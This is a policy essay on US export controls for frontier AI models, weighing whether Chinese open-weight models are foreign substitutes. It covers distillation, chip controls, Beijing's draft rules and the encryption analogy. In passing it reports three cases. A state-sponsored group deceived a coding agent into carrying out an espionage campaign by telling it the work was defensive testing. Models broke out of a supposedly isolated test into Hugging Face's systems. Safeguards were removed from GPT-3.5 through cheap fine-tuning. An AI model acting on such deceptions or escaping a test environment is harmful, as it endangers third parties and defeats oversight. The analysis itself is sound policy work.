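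Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 allows other companies to run the model, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so customers can rent access from a company with spare chips instead of owning the hardware. This makes the model easier to get, but the company renting out the chips can cut customers off.

Rental prices also show how little computing power an attack needs. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for older Claude models. Someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although DeepSeek didn't get as far into the network on each attempt. A hundred Firefox exploits at $1,000 each would cost $100,000, a small sum for an intelligence agency.

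Under the legal procedure, officials judge quantity by a rival country's military needs, not by its whole market. By that standard, the supply of GLM-5.3 was probably sufficient for China, whose companies were already running it for paying customers. For a country with few AI chips and no access to foreign data centers, officials would have to estimate how many servers its military could obtain. The number of sellers is unlikely to be a problem, since *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems.

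Hardware needs for a given level of ability also fall quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. If this continues, a model as capable as GLM-5.3 could run on a good gaming computer by late 2027. Many people who could not afford a server could then run such a model, though the best US models would presumably be far ahead by that time.

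### Why popularity is a poor test of quality

Chinese open models have spread quickly, but their popularity is weak evidence that they match the restricted US models. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that the company's models were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models, even though they performed worse than US models and were less widely adopted.

Price is probably one reason developers choose GLM-5.2. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, it offers coding abilities similar to those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. But it is much worse than Mythos 5 at hacking, so wide adoption would not show that the two models are comparable in that respect.

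Download counts are even less informative. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 once and run thousands of tests on it, while an automated system might download the same files every time it starts and never use them for anything important. People who use a model through Z.ai's own service don't download it at all. A model can also attract enormous attention without being very useful. DeepSeek's R1 caused great excitement in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues wrote that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work." That was surely an exaggeration, but a high download count would not have disproved it.

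Usage figures can help estimate how much business American companies lose to government restrictions, which is a separate question from whether foreign models are comparable. In the 1990s, officials answered counts of foreign encryption products by pointing out that few people used them. That reply is weaker for AI, since many companies now use Chinese models. But officials cannot infer from a hospital's use of Qwen to summarize records whether a foreign intelligence service could replace Mythos 5 with such a model, and the service would have no reason to report which models it had downloaded.

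## Do foreign open models depend on US technology, and will they stay available?

Chinese open-weight models depend on American technology, but the US government can use that dependence only to slow future models, because it cannot take back weights that are already public. The Chinese government has more power over future releases. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would not affect most open releases but would ban or restrict exports of some hacking abilities, the kind that led the Commerce Department to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

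### What a claimant has to disclose

Z.ai and Moonshot AI are both in Beijing, so their models would seem to come from a non-US source however the companies built them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wants to know how much the foreign product depends on American technology. A foreign availability claim should describe this dependence and give the names and value of any US-controlled parts in the product. A foreign patent, or a patent suit that an American producer lost, helps show that the technology is foreign.

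A foreign supply that depends on the United States, like the etching machine that needed American vacuum pumps, may end if the United States acts against it. BIS can reopen a finding when conditions change, so a company that won its case because of such a supply might later lose the benefit.

A model file differs from a machine in this respect, because copying GLM-5.3 requires no more Nvidia chips or answers from Claude. Its developer may have used both in training, but the training is finished. US action could still affect the next model and how many people have the hardware to run this one.

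### How distillation works

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a Chinese developer has a model that can already read and write code, and wants it to get better at repairing software. The developer collects 100,000 faulty programs and sends each one to a stronger American model, the "teacher," through a paid account. It saves the repairs, along with any reasoning the teacher shows. Then it runs the repaired programs and throws out the ones that still fail.

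The developer uses the remaining problems and their good answers to train its own model, the "student," to write those answers. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next word. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the word the teacher used, so the penalty is about 2.3 if that probability was 10% and about 0.7 if it was 50%. The training software repeatedly adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty across all the saved answers. The student gradually comes to handle new problems more like the teacher, although the developer never had the teacher's weights.

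AI companies commonly distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

A developer using this method still needs chips and a reasonably good starting model. The new model also learns little about tasks the teacher refuses to do. If the teacher refuses to write working attacks, its saved answers contain no examples of them.

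### What the accusations establish

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Anthropic alleged that they had used large numbers of fraudulent accounts to extract its models' outputs and speed up their own development, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Other American laboratories have made similar accusations, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that calls such distillation a type of intellectual property theft. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3.

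Anthropic should know a good deal about the accounts, since it can see what their users asked and how often. It is less able to tell what the companies gained. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and comparing the results. Only the Chinese companies could easily do this, and they have little reason to publish what they find. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and benefits if customers and officials think of the Chinese models as copies.

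Test scores are some indirect evidence but hard to interpret. A model that learned mostly from another model's answers should do well on common questions and worse on tasks for which its developer could not get examples. The Chinese open models fit this pattern fairly well, since they came close to US models on general tests and were much further behind at long hacking tasks. But the same pattern could appear if Chinese companies had fewer chips or had trained their models with well-known tests in mind.

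GLM-5.3 is harder to explain as a copy. It came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but only selected defenders had access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai could hardly have collected its answers in bulk through ordinary accounts. Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked most requests for exploits. Z.ai was also not one of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February. It may have learned from weaker American models, and officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Even so, Z.ai probably developed much of GLM-5.3's exploit-writing ability itself.

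If distillation does contribute a lot, the government has an argument for controlling access that the foreign availability test leaves out. An American company that sells a new model abroad also gives foreign competitors outputs to train their own models on, so keeping the model from them might delay the foreign substitute as well. An official who looked only at the substitutes on sale today would miss this benefit.

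Such a control would be hard to enforce. If Anthropic is right about the fraudulent accounts, the Chinese companies were getting its outputs by deceiving it, and a licensing rule alone would not help it detect the deception. The June order avoided this problem only because Anthropic cut off all users. A developer that has already saved a million answers can also keep training on them after it loses access.

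### American chips and Chinese models

The dependence on chips is easier to establish. US-led controls keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, as Chan reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Reuters reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) that the controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

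*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) collects several Chinese estimates of the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. He thought Chinese chips were quickly eroding Nvidia's software advantage, but said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that Chinese factories could not make enough of them. In 2025 the four biggest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while their Chinese rivals together spent less than $40 billion.

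Two years is a much longer lag than the four to eight months most testers had measured by mid-2026. Both figures could be right, because Liang was describing hardware and the testers were comparing finished models. A company with few chips can make up some of the difference by training more efficiently, by distillation, or by using most of its chips for a single model. Liang was also talking to investors, and a chip shortage is a good reason to ask them for money.

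Tighter chip controls could therefore delay or weaken the next Chinese models, but they would have less effect on existing ones. A large foreign company needs many chips to run GLM-5.3 for its staff. If it needed 800 from Nvidia, by Liang's ratio it would need about 3,200 from Huawei, which is a serious expense. But Cheung and Wang point out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to run it well. As they do, the model's users depend less on American suppliers.

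The chip shortage may even have increased the supply of open models. *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the USCC, a US government commission on China, attributes Chinese developers' focus on open releases partly to pressure from US chip controls. Webster (2026) explains how this could happen in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Chinese startups don't have enough chips to serve many customers and train their next model at the same time. If they publish the weights, customers and hosting companies provide the chips to run the model.

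Alibaba is a partial test of this explanation, because it is a big cloud provider with much more hardware than the startups. In early 2026 it kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed and sold access to it, most likely for business reasons, Webster thinks. This fits the explanation, since Alibaba can serve its own customers. But Alibaba then released the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max and asked outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue, so having plenty of chips evidently doesn't always lead a company to keep its models closed. US chip controls may still have made Chinese models both worse and easier to get.

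### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

The Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by less formal means. Webster infers that the government did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

Beijing had several reasons to let Chinese companies release open models. The models brought the companies attention, investors and foreign users. They also undercut the prices of the American companies that benefit from chip controls. In July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Cheung and Wang describe access to models as the main thing Beijing offers them. If Beijing cut off access soon afterward, it would break a promise to the governments it was courting.

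Companies also had their own reasons to release open models. Z.ai's main model was still closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that DeepSeek's success with R1 changed the minds of Z.ai's leaders, and that a Chinese company also had to be open to get into the American market because "people just don't accept your API." An API lets a customer's software use a model on the seller's computers. American customers who did not trust a Chinese company with their data could still run its open model on their own machines.

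On July 17, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster reads the speech as evidence that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, and disagrees with observers who concluded that Beijing had committed itself to open weights. Openness was the first of Xi's four points, but the second was to "ensure security and controllability," and he ended by calling for better measures against losing control of AI. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 plan, written before anyone was publishing large language models.

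Events earlier that month support him. China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, the options went as far as barring public release. Officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offense. FDD notes that Chinese authorities were already investigating Manus, a startup with ties to Meta, over possible export control violations because it tried to leave the country.

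Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop open releases, because it already monitors and controls the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He considers cyberattacks on China, or a demonstration that a model could help make a biological weapon, more plausible triggers. He adds that Beijing can wait before restricting releases. If American models are about six months ahead, Americans will probably run into any new danger first, and Chinese officials will have time to hold back the next release.

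A senior engineer at Z.ai was less worried, telling Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to threaten China with an open model, and that the United States, which has that power, already has better models. His argument is reasonable for large operations but too optimistic for small ones, since a single attack on a network needs little computing power.

### The export controls proposed in October

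On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalog of controlled technologies. The draft added or changed 40 entries, 23 of them about AI. Chinese legal scholars had been proposing something similar for months. At a roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested allowing free release of basic models after a simple filing, requiring security reviews for frontier models, and releasing little or none of the most sensitive technology.

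The draft treats different kinds of technology very differently:

| Treatment | What it would apply to |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Core technology of models trained on sensitive national data; agents for defense and critical infrastructure; generation of malicious code |
| Export restricted | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities; discovery of software flaws |
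| Easier licensing | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centers abroad |
| Outside the controls | Use through APIs, websites and apps; technology already public |

The entries on malicious code and software flaws come from EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Chan names Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max as models above the 2-trillion-parameter line. GLM-5.3 was probably the best open model at hacking, but it has only 743 billion parameters. A limit based on size would therefore have covered the two larger models and missed GLM-5.3, and Beijing would have to rely on the entries about abilities to stop a successor to it.

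The exemption for online services would let a Brazilian company keep using a Chinese model over the internet, but putting a restricted model on a server in Brazil would count as an export. Commerce did nearly the reverse to Anthropic in June, when it cut off foreigners who were using the company's models as a service.

Companies had to start registering some overseas transfers on the day the draft appeared. On October 22 an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The same account said open-source releases would get automatic licenses. It is unclear how that would work for an open model in a restricted category, such as one with 3 trillion parameters. The public could comment on the draft until November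 15, and final rules were to follow.

In an October piece called *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS described the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open-weight models. But the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was not shutting off the supply but "making clear that it can."

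Thorbecke's reading better fits the exemptions and the quick registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax. But for US export controls, what matters is which abilities Beijing holds back. Under this draft, Chinese companies could continue to publish models that write software and summarize medical records, while the government kept the best hacking abilities at home. Foreign businesses would still have a good substitute for Fable 5 in ordinary work, but nobody abroad would have a Chinese substitute for Mythos 5 at the task that had worried the US Commerce Department. China's Commerce Ministry gave a similar reason for its own controls, citing AI systems that could write and modify malicious software by themselves.

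### Released models and future models

Beijing cannot recall weights that are already public, and the draft exempts public technology. Cheung and Wang note that once people have modified the files and passed them along, neither the developer nor the government can see where they went. A company filing a foreign availability claim based on GLM-5.3 would therefore have little trouble proving that the model was available-in-fact. It could cite the draft's exemption, because BIS accepts the source country's export rules as evidence that a product is not controlled.

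The claim would be weaker for a model that Z.ai had announced but not released. BIS also lists as useful evidence a statement from a foreign official that their government will not block the sale. Such a statement would have been difficult to get in late 2026 for a Chinese model with advanced hacking capabilities.

A foreign availability claim could still succeed even if China required export licenses. BIS ordinarily treats a product as unavailable to friendly countries if they need a license from a government that controls it in cooperation with the United States. China would be imposing its controls independently, so officials would have to check whether Beijing granted the licenses.

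Foreign availability depends even more on the destination. A product is available-in-fact to a country that makes it, so Chinese export controls could make a model unavailable to Brazil but not to China. If Z.ai built a model as good as Mythos 5 and Beijing kept it at home, China's military could still use it, and an American control aimed at that military would be as futile as if Z.ai had posted the weights. But an American control meant to keep the same ability from criminals and smaller governments would become more useful, because Beijing would be keeping the Chinese model from them too.

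This also gives Washington something to negotiate about. Under the old law, a president who overrode a finding of foreign availability had to ask the supplying governments to stop the supply. In 1998 the United States got 32 governments to agree to controls on strong encryption. Neither country wants criminals to have AI that can hack automatically, and in September 2026 the two set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They could conceivably agree to withhold the most dangerous weights.

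Released models lose value as American ones improve. If Beijing blocked the export of any open model better at hacking than GLM-5.3, the effect would be small for the first few months, because GLM-5.3 would still be close to the best model anyone could download. A year later, a new US model might be far ahead of it, and an export control on that model could keep its abilities from most foreigners for much longer than six months.

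Developers in other countries could fill some of the gap by improving the models they already have. People have published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, including one from Singapore's national AI program. But adapting a model to a local language costs much less than training a stronger one, and few of these developers could replace a Chinese laboratory.

For foreign buyers, open weights are safer than a subscription but still leave them dependent on a supplier. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that in June, after the Anthropic order, the former US official Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would be at least slightly more inclined to choose Chinese open-weight models. An essay in Lawfare compares this with Ethiopia's experience of Chinese telephone equipment. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining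 power over a network it could not do without. If Beijing stopped new releases, a hospital that runs Qwen on its own computers would keep a working model but would have to look elsewhere for a better one.

### What would happen if Washington banned Chinese models?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened a debate in Washington over whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE. The model had ranked behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on several combined tests. Cheung and Wang report that by July the discussion had turned to banning open-weight models by country of origin and requiring labels that show where a model comes from.

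These proposals would affect what Americans use, but they would not make a Chinese model less available anywhere else. If Congress banned Kimi K3, a bank in São Paulo or a Russian intelligence service could keep running its copy. An American company that wanted to sell the bank a restricted model would face the same competition as before. A rule against federal agencies buying Chinese AI would have even less effect abroad, since it would cover only one customer. There may be good reasons for either measure that are unrelated to foreign availability, such as keeping government data away from software that officials don't trust.

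The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies and organizations that need a license to receive US-controlled goods and technology. Putting a Chinese developer on it would not stop Americans from downloading the company's models, but it could make it harder for the company to get American chips and software for its next model. The effect would depend on what the company was still getting from the United States, and might be small if it already trained on Chinese chips or on American chips in another country's data center.

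The US government could also try to restrict distribution. Many Chinese developers post their weights on Hugging Face, which is based in New York, and the government might order it to take them down. That would inconvenience people who download models there, but anyone who already had the files could post them on a site in another country.

A ban could still reduce the foreign supply indirectly. Moonshot and Alibaba want hosting companies to pay them for running their largest models, and under a ban they would lose the American part of that income. A ban would also weaken one of Li's stated reasons for publishing weights, which was that American customers would not otherwise accept a Chinese model. Some Chinese companies might then keep their best models closed. They could still sell access to the rest of the world, so foreign buyers would have a Chinese substitute, but the company or Beijing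 could shut it off.

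## Does the encryption comparison support the claim that model controls are futile?

The encryption comparison supports only the narrow claim that a US control on an AI model is futile against anyone who can get an equally capable foreign one. A cipher from 1990 was still good enough for anyone in 1999, but an AI model can fall behind within months, so a control on a new US model can at least delay an adversary. Whether the delay justifies the control depends mostly on how much harm earlier access to the model would cause, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

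### The argument from analogy

In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) recalls ordering a CD of the OpenBSD operating system from Sri Lanka in about 2001 and getting a T-shirt with it. The back of the shirt showed the complete source code, written in Germany, for Blowfish, a strong cipher. Weeraman argues that because strong encryption was already available abroad, US controls restricted only American sellers and their foreign customers. Weeraman sees the same reflex in the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

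Others make the comparison more cautiously. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that the encryption controls failed because knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software, and that open-weight models raise the same problem. *The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that these models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges." In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) argues more broadly that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

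As a series of premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Strong encryption cost almost nothing to copy, and capable foreign makers supplied it.
2. US export controls therefore failed to keep it from adversaries, and sent other buyers to foreign sellers.
3. AI models also cost almost nothing to copy and have capable foreign makers.
4. AI models do not differ from encryption in any way that would make controls on them work better.
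5. US controls on AI models will therefore fail too.

The conclusion does not follow without the fourth premise, which people who make the comparison seldom state.

The surveys of the 1990s confirm the first premise, but the second is only partly true. The controls did not stop a careful criminal or a foreign army from getting strong encryption, but they probably slowed its spread through ordinary American software, which the NSA cared about more.

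The government's retreat doesn't prove that the controls never worked. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) describes a gradual loosening, and a control that became untenable in 2000 may have been useful in 1995.

### How alike are the two cases?

Anyone can copy a published model, as anyone could copy a published cipher. But the June order covered models whose weights Anthropic had not released, so the company's customers never had a file to copy. Users of encryption programs had the programs themselves, and Wolfe pointed out that PGP spread around the world despite the export rules.

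Corgea's *The crypto wars are back this time over AI models* treats the two disputes as nearly the same, but concedes that a model served over the internet has "a real chokepoint," which makes a restriction easier to enforce than it ever was for encryption. It also objects that attackers were never going to apply for an export license. That is true, but the company selling access is the one that needs the license, and it can cut attackers off without their cooperation.

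The company does have to recognize the attackers first. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent through ordinary commercial accounts and told the agent it was doing defensive security tests. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organizations. Keeping foreign attackers out of a commercial service is evidently hard. But the group chose an American model when it could have downloaded Chinese ones for free, which suggests the group did not consider them equivalent.

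AI also has fewer capable foreign suppliers than encryption did. The 1999 survey found encryption products from 35 countries, while Woodward and Rogoyski report that all 50 of the top-ranked AI models come from the United States or China. No single foreign government could have cut off the supply of encryption in the 1990s. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best hacking models, as its October 2026 draft rules might do, users in other countries would have few alternatives.

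Satellite navigation may be better evidence than encryption that controls drive buyers away. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and even after it stopped in 2000, it could still deny service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think the possibility of denial was enough to make them do it. Europe is the most interesting case because it was a US ally throughout. These governments presumably had other motives too, such as jobs and prestige, and a satellite system takes many years to build. The example is therefore better evidence of the long-term harm a control can do than of whether it works in the short term.

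### Why an older model may be no substitute

A cipher only has to be strong enough that nobody can break it. Trying every key of GOST, the Russian cipher, would take about 10³⁸ times as long as trying every key of IDEA, the Swiss one, but this made no practical difference because IDEA was already far beyond any brute-force attack. Once foreigners had one good cipher, American products could offer them little more secrecy, so controls on those products denied them very little.

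AI models have not reached a comparable limit. An attacker using last year's model may face software that defenders have already fixed with this year's. By mid-2026 the best open-weight models were roughly three to eight months behind the best US models, depending on the tester and the task, and on some hacking tests the difference in scores was large. A foreign model that is a perfect substitute for a US model could therefore become a poor one within a year.

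Some tasks do have a threshold, though, beyond which a more capable model may add nothing. A hospital that wants to summarize patient records, for example, needs a model that does this reliably. The same could be true of some dangerous tasks. If an open-weight model could reliably guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, controlling a better model would do little to reduce that danger. The encryption comparison works well for such tasks, because a control is useful only until an open model becomes good enough.

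### Writing a cipher and training a model

One or two talented people could develop strong encryption. Two cryptographers developed IDEA, and Wolfe credits one man in Auckland, Peter Smith, with LUC, a competitor to the leading American public-key encryption system. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the recipient has the private key needed to read it.

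Few organizations can afford to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the longer trend since 2016 continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual scale for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly as much electricity as a small city.

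Reaching a given level of performance costs much less once someone else has reached it. Better training methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model two years later would take one-eighth of the computing power, or about $125 million worth at the same prices. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state "can always build last year's model." The high cost of training helps explain why foreign models lag and so few countries make them, but it doesn't prevent foreign developers from catching up with any particular US model.

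### Interception and denial

The two kinds of control also have different purposes. The encryption controls could help the NSA keep reading most foreign messages even if a terrorist group had a strong Finnish encryption program. The US government restricted Anthropic's models to keep particular adversaries from getting a harmful ability, or at least to delay their getting it. If a hostile spy agency gets an equivalent model, the control has failed against that agency, even if millions of ordinary foreigners have nothing similar.

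This difference both hurts and helps the case for model controls. The NSA's best argument, that controls kept strong encryption from becoming the default, gives little support to a control aimed at a few determined adversaries. But such a control might still deny those adversaries the best hacking model even if most foreign businesses switched to Chinese models for office work. A similar switch to strong foreign encryption would have defeated much of the purpose of the 1990s controls.

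Courts may also allow the government more freedom to control models than it had to control encryption. In 1999 and 2000, appeals courts treated encryption source code as protected speech. An essay in Lawfare argues that this protection should not extend to model weights, because people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights only instruct machines. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights.

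### How much is a delay worth?

Wolfe cited a 1982 National Research Council panel that thought export controls worked only if the United States was the sole source or if the only other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls. AI clearly doesn't meet that condition, because China has its own developers. But the rule doesn't address a foreign supplier that is several months behind. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an essay that opposes limits on American open weights, accepts that export controls "may buy time."

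A simple formula can help estimate what that time is worth:

**Net benefit = (h × m × s) − c**

- *h* is the harm avoided per month if no adversary had another way to get the ability.
- *m* is the number of months until a foreign equivalent appears.
- *s* is the share of adversaries with no other access in the meantime, assuming that each would do about the same amount of harm.
- *c* is the cost of the control, including lost sales and lost trust.

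Suppose, using invented figures, that adversaries would do $200 million of damage a month with the model, that half of this damage would come from adversaries with no other access, and that the control costs $400 million. If a foreign equivalent already exists, the control prevents no damage and loses $400 million. If an equivalent appears after three months, the control prevents $300 million of damage, for a net loss of $100 million. If it appears after nine months, the control prevents $900 million of damage, for a net gain of $500 million. The control breaks even if the equivalent takes four months to appear.

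The table also shows what happens if one of these assumptions changes. All figures are invented and show the net benefit in millions of dollars.

| Lag | First example | Harm of $20 million a month | Harm of $2 billion a month | Only 10% have no other access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | −400 | −400 | −400 | −400 |
| 3 months | −100 | −370 | +2,600 | −340 |
| 9 months | +500 | −310 | +8,600 | −220 |

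With no lag, the control is a pure loss, however dangerous the ability is. The futility argument from encryption rests on the assumption that the same is true of models. Michael Aaron Cody seems to view the June order this way in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), where he writes that the order's reversal showed how hard it was to sustain a restriction while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. That description fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5, which had no close foreign equivalent in June.

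If there is a lag, the result usually depends mostly on the harm per month. Testers' estimates of the lag in mid-2026 differed by a factor of two or three, while reasonable people could easily disagree about the harm by a factor of 100. In the table, a hundredfold increase in monthly harm changes the result over nine months from a loss of $310 million to a gain of $8.6 billion.

The share of adversaries with no other access can also decide the result. If nine in ten already have a secret model, stolen weights or false accounts, even a nine-month lag is too short to justify the control in the first example. Foreign militaries are probably much more likely to have such access than small criminal gangs are.

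#### Costs that grow with time

The lag matters less if the cost of the control builds up month by month. In the first example, the control avoids $100 million of damage a month. If it cost $80 million a month and nothing up front, it would be worthwhile with any lag. If it cost $120 million a month, a longer lag would only increase the loss. A short lag can make a control fail that would have succeeded with a longer one only if some of the cost is the same however long the control lasts. One such cost is the loss of a customer who never trusts an American supplier again, and much of the harm from the 18-day shutdown in June was probably of this kind.

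Once a foreign equivalent appears, a control keeps costing money but prevents no further harm, which is a good reason to give controls an expiration date.

#### What counts as harm avoided?

Officials have to subtract any harm the control causes from the harm it avoids. If a control takes the model away from people who would use it to fix software flaws, *h* could be negative, and a longer control would then do more damage. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country could lose access to the best models for defense while its attackers still had models nearly as good.

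Export controls also cannot prevent some of the harm from frontier models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems while running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was an isolated test. Weeraman cites the disclosure as a sign that not all of the worry about AI is for show. The break-in is a real reason to worry, but keeping foreigners from using the models would not have prevented it.

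A delay could also be worth more than the damage it directly prevents. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, as central to the debate over US technology controls. If a rival developer could use a US frontier model to speed up its own research, denying it that model might also delay the rival's next model. The lag would then grow, and a control that at first looked barely worthwhile could prove valuable.

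### When a control shortens the lag

A control can also make the foreign equivalent arrive sooner. Suppose Chinese developers would need nine months to match a US model without a control, and officials assume they would need as long with one. But customers who lose access to the US model switch to Chinese ones, and the extra money lets the developers match the US model in five months. With the figures from the first example, officials would expect a gain of $500 million but get only $100 million.

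If Chinese developers then used their new income to match the next US model in three months, a control on that model would lose $100 million. The two controls together would gain nothing, although each would have gained $500 million if the lag had stayed at nine months.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives some evidence that developers adapt to controls. It argues that DeepSeek compensated for its lack of advanced chips by managing memory better and using synthetic data (training material generated by software). But it also accepts that the chip controls limited Chinese companies' computing power. A shortage of chips gives a company a reason to use computing power more efficiently, whereas a lack of access to Fable 5 does not. The controls on models might even lengthen the lag by leaving Chinese developers with fewer answers to use for distillation.

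Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* warns that friendly countries may start developing their own alternatives if they find US policy protectionist or unpredictable. But Woodward and Rogoyski find that no country besides the United States and China is credibly on a path to building a frontier model independently, and that most countries adapt existing open-weight models instead. If an ally did this, American companies would lose sales, but adversaries would not get a better model any sooner unless the ally's money went to Chinese developers trying to catch up.

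### The marginal risk test

The delay formula is about denying foreigners a model. When a developer wants to publish a model's weights, officials face the related question of how much the model would add to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed answering it by assessing what they called marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a meeting at Columbia, lists the six steps of this assessment.

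Suppose an American company wants to publish a model that is about as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. An analyst would take these steps:

1. Specify the threat, such as criminals breaking into hospitals through outdated browsers.
2. Estimate the existing risk, including what the criminals could do with GLM-5.3, ordinary hacking tools or hired experts.
3. Look at existing defenses, such as software updates and backups.
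4. Find evidence of how much risk the new model would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For the fourth step, the company could give GLM-5.3 to one group of testers and its own new model to another, and have both groups attack the same 100 simulated hospitals. If the first group broke into 30 and the second into 32, the new model would seem to add little risk. If the second group broke into 60, the new model would add a lot, even though criminals already had a good free model.

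This test allows more kinds of substitutes than the legal test for foreign availability, including American models, closed-weight models and older technology. It also covers whether defenders could cope with the added risk.

Kapoor and colleagues found that marginal risk was low in some cases, but that existing research was insufficient to measure it for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They did not conclude that open models were safe. They thought much of the disagreement arose because studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. By 2026, government testers had filled part of the research gap on hacking by giving open and closed models the same tasks.

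#### What others have said about the test

The Commerce Department agency that advised against restricting open weights in July 2024 used much the same approach. *The Open Weight Paradox* adds that people can also remove safeguards from closed-weight models. It cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20. This lowers the marginal risk of publishing a similar model. But OpenAI could inspect its customers' training data and close the service, and nobody can do either for a model that people have already downloaded.

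Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that developers cannot recall released weights. Underestimating a model's risk is therefore much harder to correct than overestimating it, because a developer that overestimates the risk can still publish the model a few months later.

Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that they should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk, because even their ordinary use can cause foreseeable harm. A low marginal risk does not answer this argument, just as a new car still needs brakes even if it is no more dangerous than the cars already on the road.

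### Can many small additions add up?

Comparing each model only with the ones already available can hide a large increase in potential damage over time. Suppose that each new open-weight model lets attackers do 5% more damage than the best previous one. After 20 releases, the damage would be about 2.7 times as high as at the start. An American developer could justify its release by pointing to the latest Chinese model, and a Chinese developer could then point to the American one.

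Encryption had much less of this problem, because once there was one cipher that nobody could break, further ones added almost nothing. The legal procedure for foreign availability guards against a similar buildup through its rule on series of small licenses.

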